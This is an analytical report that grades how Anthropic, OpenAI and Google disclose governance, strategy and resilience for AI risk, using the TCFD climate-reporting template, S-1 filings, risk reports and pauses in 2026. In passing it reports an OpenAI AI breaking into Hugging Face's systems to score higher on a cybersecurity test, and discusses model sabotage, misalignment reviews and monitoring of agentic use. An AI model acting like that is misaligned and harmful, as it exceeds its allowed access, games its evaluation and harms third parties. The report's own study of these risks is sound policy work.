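The Trust's choice of directors is the best-documented use of an oversight power. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, a physician-scientist and chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. The Trust's chair, Buddy Shah, has also credited the Trust with appointing Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, in a statement Anthropic published when two trustees left. The Trust also chooses its own new members. Anthropic (2026) announced on 9 July that the Trust had picked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

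Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its power to request an external review by the time of the August Risk Report. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least request one for the next report.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the August report, but this does not show that the Trust asked for a review, because Anthropic can also arrange one itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of their text. They said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during the company's review of their text. These terms were still tighter than Anthropic's policy, which requires external reviewers to protect confidential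 information but otherwise lets them publish what they like. METR expects different terms in future.

Anthropic's policy does not require its board to answer outside criticism, or the company to publish any response the directors give. The board need not answer METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, which found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion on that subject.

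The board has to approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, so it has probably approved all four revisions since the February rewrite. The policy's changelog describes what changed but doesn't mention a vote or any objections.

In October 2024, Anthropic also published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. The company judged that the risk from all four was minimal. The list is useful because readers can compare the failures with the rules, but it doesn't include the board's view of them.

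OpenAI's clearest record of a safety decision is its September announcement that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for such findings, but OpenAI introduces this one with "we now believe", which does not identify who made the judgement. The company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Neither decision is evidence that the board overruled anyone.

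The Astra case shows how an outsider can check a plan against events. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra seems to have reached that level while the update was still unpublished.

### What the documents leave out about the boards

None of the three safety frameworks includes the number of board meetings on safety or an example of something the directors refused. Refusals are especially hard to find because so much safety reporting accompanies a release, and a model blocked by the board might never get a system card.

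The documents are a little more informative about what directors see. Anthropic's policy requires the board and the Trust to receive the Risk Report and the internal comments on it. The public can read most of the report but not the comments, which may be the best evidence of where employees disagreed. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the Trust. The company plans to publish such a report annually, so the trustees could use it regularly to describe their work.

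Information about directors' expertise is patchy. Anthropic said that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience is relevant to deciding whether a product is safe enough to release, but it is not technical knowledge of AI. A reader would need similar details for all the directors to judge whether the board as a whole could challenge a risk assessment.

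The frameworks do not link executives' pay to safety either. US securities rules require companies to describe their directors' experience and executives' pay in certain filings, so some of the missing information may be in Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed to sell shares, and in the annual proxy statement from Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The developers give reasons for withholding some information. Anthropic's reasons for redacting Risk Reports include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose when it has redacted something and aims to explain why briefly. OpenAI may redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property or safety. Google mentions confidentiality and proprietary information when it discusses sharing findings with governments.

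These are reasons for withholding technical details, and the companies give no separate reason for saying so little about their boards. Some of these reasons would apply to a board paper on how a model could help someone make a weapon, but they would hardly apply to the number of times a committee met. Directors may also speak more freely if their discussions stay private, but a company could publish the dates, topics and outcomes of meetings without publishing who said what.

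### Coverage grades for governance

These grades are based on the safety documents and company announcements. They do not take account of the S-1 or Alphabet's proxy statement.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (a): How does the board oversee severe risks? | Partial | Partial | Empty |
| Governance (b): Which managers assess and manage those risks, and what can they decide? | Full | Full | Partial |

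Anthropic and OpenAI get partial grades for board oversight because they explain their directors' powers but publish little about how the directors have used them. Anthropic's answer is more detailed than OpenAI's. Google's answer is empty because its framework doesn't identify a role for the board. If Alphabet's proxy statement describes one, Google's grade could rise to partial.

The question about managers covers only who they are and what they can decide, so clear rules are enough for a full grade. OpenAI's full grade is the less secure of the two because the company is rewriting the framework that contains its answer. Google gets a partial grade because it says someone has to accept the residual risk before certain deployments but doesn't say who.

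## Strategy disclosures on how AI risk affects the business

The TCFD's first two strategy items cover a company's risks and opportunities over time and their effect on its business and finances. AI developers describe dangers at length in their safety documents, but they seldom say when they expect those dangers to arise and almost never estimate their financial cost.

### Anthropic's case for continuing

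In its February Risk Report, Anthropic explained why it goes on building models that could do severe harm. It concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", by this reasoning:

1. The risk from its models is low in each of the four categories that it treats as priorities.
2. A company at the frontier, meaning one with some of the world's most capable models, can do useful things that it could not do otherwise.
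3. Developing and deploying models keeps Anthropic at the frontier, so continuing is better for society than stopping.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up AI or other powerful technologies dangerously | Very low |
| A model helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
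| A model helps people make new and worse ones | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic lists several benefits of its position. It can put extra effort into valuable uses of AI, such as health care and education. Its examples include discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits and software connectors for scientific literature, which more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. It can also develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy and lawmakers to require. Finally, it believes policymakers take its warnings more seriously because it builds leading models.

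The benefits do not have to be very large if the risks are as low as Anthropic thinks. Its argument therefore depends mostly on the risk ratings for now, but the company writes that its section on benefits may become more "load-bearing" if risks rise.

### How well the premises hold up

A rating such as "very low" is hard to weigh against a benefit. Anthropic writes in an appendix that it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size and adding the results, but the ratings in the report are in words. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 50 million people. At a one-in-a-million chance, the expected toll is 50 deaths, and at one in 10,000 it is 5,000. Many people would call both chances very low, but it would take a hundred times as much benefit to outweigh the second.

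Anthropic has also revised some of its February ratings. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic's August Risk Report raised its rating of the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that the company also disclosed in August that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in its exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded a February verdict as a result. Anthropic seems to have reached that verdict believing that its safeguards covered more than they did, though this is not evidence that any contractor wanted a weapon.

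Counting METR's criticism of the conclusion on automated research, Anthropic has revised or an outside reviewer has disputed at least three of the four ratings. The August ratings have also had some outside scrutiny, though Jurkovic and colleagues at METR described their review of the misalignment section as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic says one limitation of that section is that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

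The argument can still hold after a rise from "very low" to "low", but it then depends more on the benefits. The test is what Anthropic adds that the world would otherwise lack, and the company accepts this by concentrating on its effects "beyond those of the industry as a whole". Some of its examples meet the test more easily than others. It probably takes a leading developer to work out how to protect a leading developer's models from theft without crippling the business, whereas any profitable software company could give nonprofits a discount.

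The same test applies to the benefits in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report. Anthropic says that people working with Claude found more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are substantial benefits of capable AI, but they support the case for Anthropic in particular only if a competitor's model would not have done the same work at about the same time.

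The argument is least settled on acceleration. Anthropic accepts that it may help other developers build dangerous systems sooner. They could train on its models' outputs, learn from leaked ideas, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI makes money. By reserving computing power, Anthropic also encourages suppliers to build more. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic does not claim to know which effect is larger.

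The report calls acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" in its final verdict, near the end of the main text. The executive summary gives almost the same verdict without the caveat, so anyone who reads only the summary gets a more confident conclusion. By October the company had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Commitments of that size make it hard to treat acceleration as a side issue.

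### When the developers expect the risks to arrive

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says it is plausible that "as soon as early 2027" the company's systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. This includes work in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself. Early 2027 was about a year away when Anthropic first published the Roadmap in February 2026, and weeks or months away by December.

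The Roadmap also has a section on advances that could come "in the next few months", which is mostly about new biological and chemical weapons. In a May update, Anthropic mentions that powerful AI may arrive within one to two years. All of these horizons are short by the standards of climate reporting, and the Roadmap has nothing comparable to the flour company's forecast of floods by 2050. A company could set out which risks it expects in one, three and ten years, though a long forecast might be of little use in a field that changes this fast.

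Leaving out the long term matters because most of the danger may lie there. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. This is compatible with a rating of "low", because Amodei's estimate covers AI in general and extends into the future, while a Risk Report rates Anthropic's own systems at around the time of writing. But a reader who relied only on the ratings would get a very different impression of what Amodei expects.

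OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks appear to have no equivalent date. Neither company estimates when its models will reach its capability thresholds. OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it predicted only the order of those two events and not when they would happen.

Both companies are also less explicit than Anthropic about weighing benefits against risks. OpenAI (2026) begins its June public policy agenda with its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the first of its five guiding principles is democratization. Readers cannot check these statements of purpose as they could a list of results. Google promotes its models' strengths in product announcements and covers their dangers in safety reports, but it appears not to have published an overall judgement comparing the two.

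### Missing figures on revenue, costs and liability

Anthropic's February report examines whether the company should continue, but has no section on how much money depends on the answer. The S-1 contains some of that information.

A developer's newest models are often its most capable and therefore the most likely to need stronger safeguards. Azhar (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Mowshowitz puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the same share applied to that quarter, these recent models brought in at least $13.4 billion.

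Developers also release small, cheap models, so a new model is not always dangerous. Splitting revenue by the level of protection each model needs would be more informative. Anthropic already sorts its models this way. In February it kept Claude Sonnet 4 under its basic ASL-2 protections and Claude Opus 4.6 under the stricter ASL-3 protections, so it would only have to add the sales figures.

Information on what safeguards cost the business is harder to find. The February report says that wider filters against new biological weapons could hold back useful medical research. Anthropic was not sure that any way of making the risk from these weapons very low would be worth the loss to society. The company does not estimate how the filters would affect its own sales.

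The Roadmap comes closer to disclosing how AI risk affects the business. Anthropic has built prototype computing environments with extreme security, partly to find out how much they would reduce productivity. It reported on the project in October but did not include the result. In May, it said it had postponed the work to concentrate on other security improvements. The postponement shows that safety projects compete for resources, but not how large those resources are.

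Data retention may be a safeguard that drives customers away. In May, Anthropic was changing how it keeps data for certain future models, for safety reasons. Mowshowitz lists data retention issues with Claude Fable, one of its later models, among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter. The two may not be connected, and Mowshowitz also mentions competition from OpenAI's Astra and customers' dislike of some Claude models. If they are, investors would want an estimate of the lost sales. Safety researchers would too, because a company will be most tempted to weaken expensive safeguards.

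Disclosing total spending on safety would be useful, but that spending is difficult to define because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell. US accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not to separate out safety. A developer could publish a figure with its own definition and keep the definition the same from year to year.

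Investors learn much more about liability than readers of the safety documents do. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit. The company's insurance also did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In a passage quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic incident "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to pay. The company, and probably the victims, would then bear much of the loss.

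### What else the S-1 adds

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is more than four times as long as the one Meta published when it went public. A longer section is not necessarily more specific, since companies have a legal incentive to mention anything that might go wrong.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most concrete link between a safety decision and sales. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. The company also told them that customers might delay or cancel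 purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic also told investors that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Investors should therefore expect it to give up some profit for safety, but they would have to guess how much.

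Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Nolan thought it had perhaps the wildest risk disclosures of any company trying to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. They are using different standards, since the warnings are extreme for a share offering but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's own staff say in public.

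The filing also shows how much Anthropic is relying on growth. Its computing commitments of $800 billion would equal about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Sales rose 45% in that quarter, and Anthropic is planning to earn that much far sooner, but Azhar concluded that the filing leaves open whether growth can continue fast enough to pay for the computing power.

### One risk told to two audiences

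Anthropic mentions automated AI research in both its safety documents and its S-1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company changed what it told investors about it between the original filing on 26 October and the amendments on 2 and 10 November.

| | Safety documents | S-1 and amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Fast progress could upset the balance of power between nations or, if AI systems had dangerous goals, lead to catastrophe | Anthropic could lose sight of processes that become hard for people to understand and control |
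| Opportunity | Enormous benefits from faster research | A competitive necessity, in Mowshowitz's reading |
| Pace | In August, early signs pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of two | Anthropic might recognise a speed-up only after it has happened |
| Timing | Full automation plausible as soon as early 2027 | On 2 November, Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold |

The S-1 and the Risk Report differ most in how they treat the opportunity from self-improving AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, this technology is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The Risk Report lists the same development as one of four possible routes to catastrophe. Each account is reasonable for its audience, but a reader of only one would miss that the company's main commercial opportunity is also one of its main risks. The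 TCFD's strategy questions should bring out this connection.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Companies have a legal reason to make such corrections. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet for allegedly presenting a security problem as a possibility after it had already occurred.

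Neither the public nor investors got the full evidence. METR, which had access to the unredacted August report, thought the public version understated the acceleration. It calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under two. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on expected future models. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which models, how much acceleration or when.

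### Filings by Alphabet and OpenAI

Alphabet has warned investors about AI since its annual report for 2018, in which it wrote that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that damage its brands and reduce demand. The warning describes a real business effect, but so broadly that a reader could hardly check it. Alphabet is also much larger than its AI laboratory, and in 2023 it began reporting the cost of developing its general AI models together with various corporate costs. This makes it difficult to isolate the cost of Gemini, let alone the cost of its safeguards.

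OpenAI has no public filing to compare. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had confidentially submitted its paperwork for a share offering, as US rules permit. In September, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not go public in 2026 and was prioritising safety. If safety concerns did delay the offering, they had a large effect on OpenAI's financial planning. However, a press report cannot replace the company's own account of what the delay would cost and how it would raise money in the meantime.

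### Coverage grades for the first two strategy questions

| Question | Developer | Safety documents alone | With securities filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy (a): Which risks and opportunities over the short, medium and long term? | Anthropic | Partial | Partial |
| | OpenAI | Partial | Partial |
| | Google | Partial | Partial |
| Strategy (b): How do they affect business, strategy and financial planning? | Anthropic | Partial | Partial |
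| | OpenAI | Empty | Empty |
| | Google | Empty | Partial |

All three developers identify risks, but none sorts them into short, medium and long term, so their grades for Strategy (a) fall between empty and full. Anthropic has the strongest answer because it gives a date for automated research.

Anthropic barely earns a partial grade on Strategy (b) from its safety documents. It explains why it continues to build models despite the risks and describes some changes to its plans, but it omits the financial effects. The S-1 improves the disclosure a great deal, but the grade remains partial because readers still cannot tell how much revenue depends on the models that need the strongest safeguards. The S-1 is also preliminary, and Anthropic can still amend it.

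Alphabet's general warnings raise Google's grade to partial. OpenAI's empty grade is the most debatable, since the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August. OpenAI would get a partial grade if it explained how that pause affected its release schedule or sales.

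## Strategic resilience and whether plans hold under different futures

Under the TCFD's third strategy item, a company describes several futures and explains how well its strategy would hold up in each, as the flour company did for 2°C and 4°C of warming. It has to choose futures different enough to strain its plan and work out how each would affect its sales, costs and finances. Companies rarely answer this item in full in their climate reports.

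The hardest futures for an AI developer are those in which a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguards for it are ready, a rival releases a similar model with weaker protection, or a government puts strict limits on advanced AI. A resilience statement would explain what the company would do in each case and whether it could afford to do it.

### Why capability thresholds do not answer the question

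Most rules in safety frameworks have the form "if the model can do X, add safeguard Y". Such a rule belongs under risk management. It leaves open whether Y will be ready when the model reaches X, and whether the company can withstand the delay if Y isn't ready.

The flour company's flood rule has the same limits. Closing the mill when the river reaches three metres protects the workers, but an investor would also want to know how long the mill might stay closed, whether other mills could fill its orders and how the company would pay its staff in the meantime.

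Suppose a safeguard will take S months to finish and a model will reach the threshold in T months. If S is larger than T, then:

gap = S − T

Until the safeguard is ready, the developer can hold the model back, go ahead without the safeguard, or relax the rule. Holding the model back costs more the longer the delay lasts and the more the model would have earned, which increases the pressure on the developer to go ahead or relax the rule.

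Google's Frontier Safety Framework makes some allowance for timing through "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust these thresholds to keep the safety buffer adequate. But Google writes that it may choose specific safeguards only once a model reaches the critical level. Google therefore has a way to estimate T, but its framework contains no estimate of S.

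Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Readers could learn from it what Anthropic would do, but not what a pause would cost. Anthropic dropped the unconditional version of this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

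### Commitments that depend on competitors

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any that slowed down alone could lose ground. All three frameworks therefore have provisions that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic sets out its version in Appendix A of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of its three scenarios apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

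- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes that its lead is significant.
- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can.
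- **General upleveling.** A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

This table is the closest thing to a resilience disclosure in the three frameworks, since it describes several futures and a response to each. However, the conditions are demanding because a single careless or secretive competitor would rule out the second scenario. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

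The table also has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic wouldn't be clearly ahead in that future, and its competitors wouldn't all be careful, so neither commitment to delay would apply. Yet Anthropic used a very similar future to justify giving up its unconditional pause, and wrote that it "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". In such a race, Anthropic could argue that its own models add little to the risk, with approval from the board and the Trust if that argument played a major role. It says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the table, but doesn't commit to doing so.

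OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model at either of the framework's two levels of dangerous ability, High or Critical, without comparable protection. OpenAI must share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger. This gives OpenAI a way to limit the sales it would lose to a less careful company, but the clause includes no estimate of those losses or indication of how long OpenAI would accept them before changing its requirements.

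Google applies a similar idea when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Google may also judge its security adequate if it matches the security of similar models, whereas OpenAI has to remain more protective than its rival. For models that could fully automate AI research, Google recommends security strong enough to involve "substantial innovation costs", but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

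| Future | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Delays as needed until it can argue that risk is contained | No specific provision | No specific provision |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Matches or exceeds them, with delay as needed | No specific provision | May treat matching their security as adequate |
| A competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards | May argue that its own added risk is low | May lower its requirements but must stay more protective | May count this as evidence that its own release adds little risk |
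| Governments strictly limit advanced AI | No specific provision | No specific provision | No specific provision |

Every entry describes how the company would handle risk. None includes a figure for lost sales, extra costs or how long a delay the company could bear.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold in August

OpenAI's framework has a stronger rule for Critical cyber capability than for most other dangers. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A reader would therefore have expected OpenAI to publish a new standard first, or else to stop development until it had one.

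The question became urgent in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was already dealing with an incident in which its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's concerns about it soon followed:

- **7 August.** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's agentic uses for risky actions.
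- **18 August.** OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, on the latest models meant for release. Some Astra training already met the new requirements, but many other workloads remained paused.
- **1 September.** OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.
- **3 September.** OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, all paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days.

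The release began only 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI paused part of its work, designed stronger protections while other work continued, and launched the model without publishing a new framework.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework requires the company to specify standards before resuming development, not to publish them. By 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to apply them. Its *Safety overview*, published with the release, also describes stricter isolation and encryption of saved versions of the model. But the August posts don't identify these measures as the framework's missing Critical standard, so an outsider couldn't tell exactly when the condition for resuming had been met.

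OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that a misaligned model with these skills could cause harm during internal development as well as after release. Holding back a release would therefore not have been enough to contain the danger, and waiting for safeguards at this level can mean stopping research, which also delays later models.

OpenAI said that securing its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run a model. That percentage is the closest OpenAI comes to giving a figure for the effect of safety on its business. The August posts don't convert it into money or give an original release date for Astra, so readers can't calculate how much revenue the pause deferred.

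Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but Adler wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A resilience statement would help make pacing predictable, since the company would have to describe its response before the event.

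### Anthropic's November threshold and training delay

A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which it defines as a doubling.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If AI systems would normally improve ninefold in a year on some measure, they would have to improve about 81-fold (9 × 9) in that year. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to accelerate further. Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down.

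The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this point:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats
- test its models' alignment systematically
- get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programs
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one outside reviewer

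Anthropic commits to a pause only in the first two scenarios in Appendix A. Investors had even less reason to expect a slowdown. After reading the S-1 in October, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would pace its development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. METR thought the threshold might already have been crossed by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned against that view.

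The finding did not make clear whether Appendix A applied. The appendix's first two scenarios require a highly capable model that already exists or is coming soon, but Anthropic based its finding on future models that it did not name. Anthropic also did not tell investors how its plans would change. It was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and two days later Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

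The delay became public on 30 November, when Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It had also reassigned more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety projects. Dario Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and said no incident had prompted it.

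*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic was ready to train the model before its safeguards were good enough, and it expected to need at least six weeks to close the gap. A capability threshold leaves out this kind of gap.

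Readers of OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy might have expected a stronger response from OpenAI in August and a weaker one from Anthropic in November. Anthropic's policy allowed the delay because it lets the company take extra precautions, but it gave readers no reason to predict the delay. One voluntary delay also doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the gap were six months.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. The immediate loss of revenue is probably small, since customers can still buy the existing models. Releasing the next model late could matter more, because the company's revenue depends heavily on recent models.

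According to Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. That should comfortably cover a six-week delay. A much longer delay is harder to judge, because the $131 billion is about 16% of Anthropic's roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Investors would need to know when those payments are due and whether Anthropic could postpone them.

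*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps building better AI by itself. Such a law would restrict the technology that Mowshowitz sees at the core of Anthropic's business plan, so Amodei's own proposal also raises the question of whether that plan would hold under strict limits.

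The two positions are compatible if the law binds every serious competitor, because none could then win by going faster. But the law might not cover a foreign developer, and slower progress could leave Anthropic with computing power it has agreed to buy but can't use profitably. In a resilience statement, Anthropic would test its business plan against the law its chief executive is proposing.

### A worked example of a resilience statement

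The developer and all the figures in this example are invented.

A hypothetical developer earns $24 billion a year, or $2 billion a month, from its top model. In four months, it expects a new model to take over those sales and cross a threshold that calls for much stronger security. The security work will take nine months, so holding the new model back until it is done would delay release by 9 − 4 = 5 months and defer 5 × $2 billion = $10 billion in sales. For simplicity, the developer has no other income and can't keep selling the old model during the delay.

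The company's safety framework says, "We will not release a model above this threshold until our security meets the required standard." The rule is clear, but the company may not be able to afford to follow it. Suppose it has $6 billion in cash and costs of $1.5 billion a month. Five months without sales would cost $7.5 billion, leaving it $1.5 billion short.

The result changes with the future that the company tests:

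| Future | Months held back | Revenue deferred | Cash after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold arrives in nine months | 0 | $0 | $6 billion |
| The threshold arrives in four months, as expected | 5 | $10 billion | $1.5 billion short |
| The threshold arrives in two months | 7 | $14 billion | $4.5 billion short |
| The threshold arrives in four months and a new law bans release for a year | 12 | $24 billion | $12 billion short |

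A competitor could turn some of the deferred revenue into a permanent loss. If 30% of customers switched to a rival during the five-month wait and never returned, the company would lose $3 billion of the $10 billion and earn $600 million a month less afterwards.

A useful resilience statement might read:

> We expect to reach the threshold five months before our security is ready. We will hold the model back, which will defer $10 billion in revenue and leave us $1.5 billion short of cash, so we have arranged a $2 billion loan. The loan would not be enough if we reached the threshold in two months or the law banned release for a year. We are therefore spending $1 billion now to finish the security work in six months instead of nine. That would reduce the expected gap to two months and the deferred revenue to $4 billion.

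The extra $1 billion would bring forward $6 billion of revenue, so the company has a financial reason to start the security work early. Safety researchers would learn that the company has set aside money to keep its promise in the expected case, but that the promise would be at risk in two others. Both groups could later check whether the security work took six months.

A real company might not want to publish all these figures, because competitors could use the release date and attackers might learn when its security was weakest. The company could instead give ranges, such as a gap of three to six months, and describe the security work in general terms. Readers could still tell whether it had tested its plan against a long delay.

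### Coverage grades for strategic resilience

These grades for Strategy (c) show how well the company's strategy would hold up in different futures, including one with strict limits on advanced AI.

| Developer | Safety documents alone | With securities filings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI | Empty | Empty |
| Google | Empty | Empty |

Anthropic gets a partial grade because Appendix A describes several futures and explains when the company would delay its plans. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic expects to lose without self-improving AI, the S-1 adds a future in which the company's strategy would fail. Neither document covers a future with strict limits on advanced AI, and Appendix A doesn't estimate costs.

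OpenAI's clause on careless competitors describes a change to its safeguards but not the effect on its strategy. Its rule on halting development comes closer to describing that effect, but OpenAI doesn't explain how long it could sustain a halt. The August posts record how OpenAI handled one event and don't compare different futures.

Google's framework also covers how competitors affect its judgement of risk, but not how they affect its business. Alphabet doesn't test its plans against alternative futures in its general warnings about AI either. Its size may make a long delay to a Gemini model easier to bear than it would be for Anthropic or OpenAI, and a short explanation of that with figures would be enough for a partial grade.

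## Risk management disclosures on finding, assessing and reducing risk

The TCFD's first two risk management items cover identifying, assessing and managing risks. AI developers write more about these subjects than about anything else in the template. Readers can often compare a rule in a safety framework with the result in a system card or risk report.

### Which dangers each company looks for

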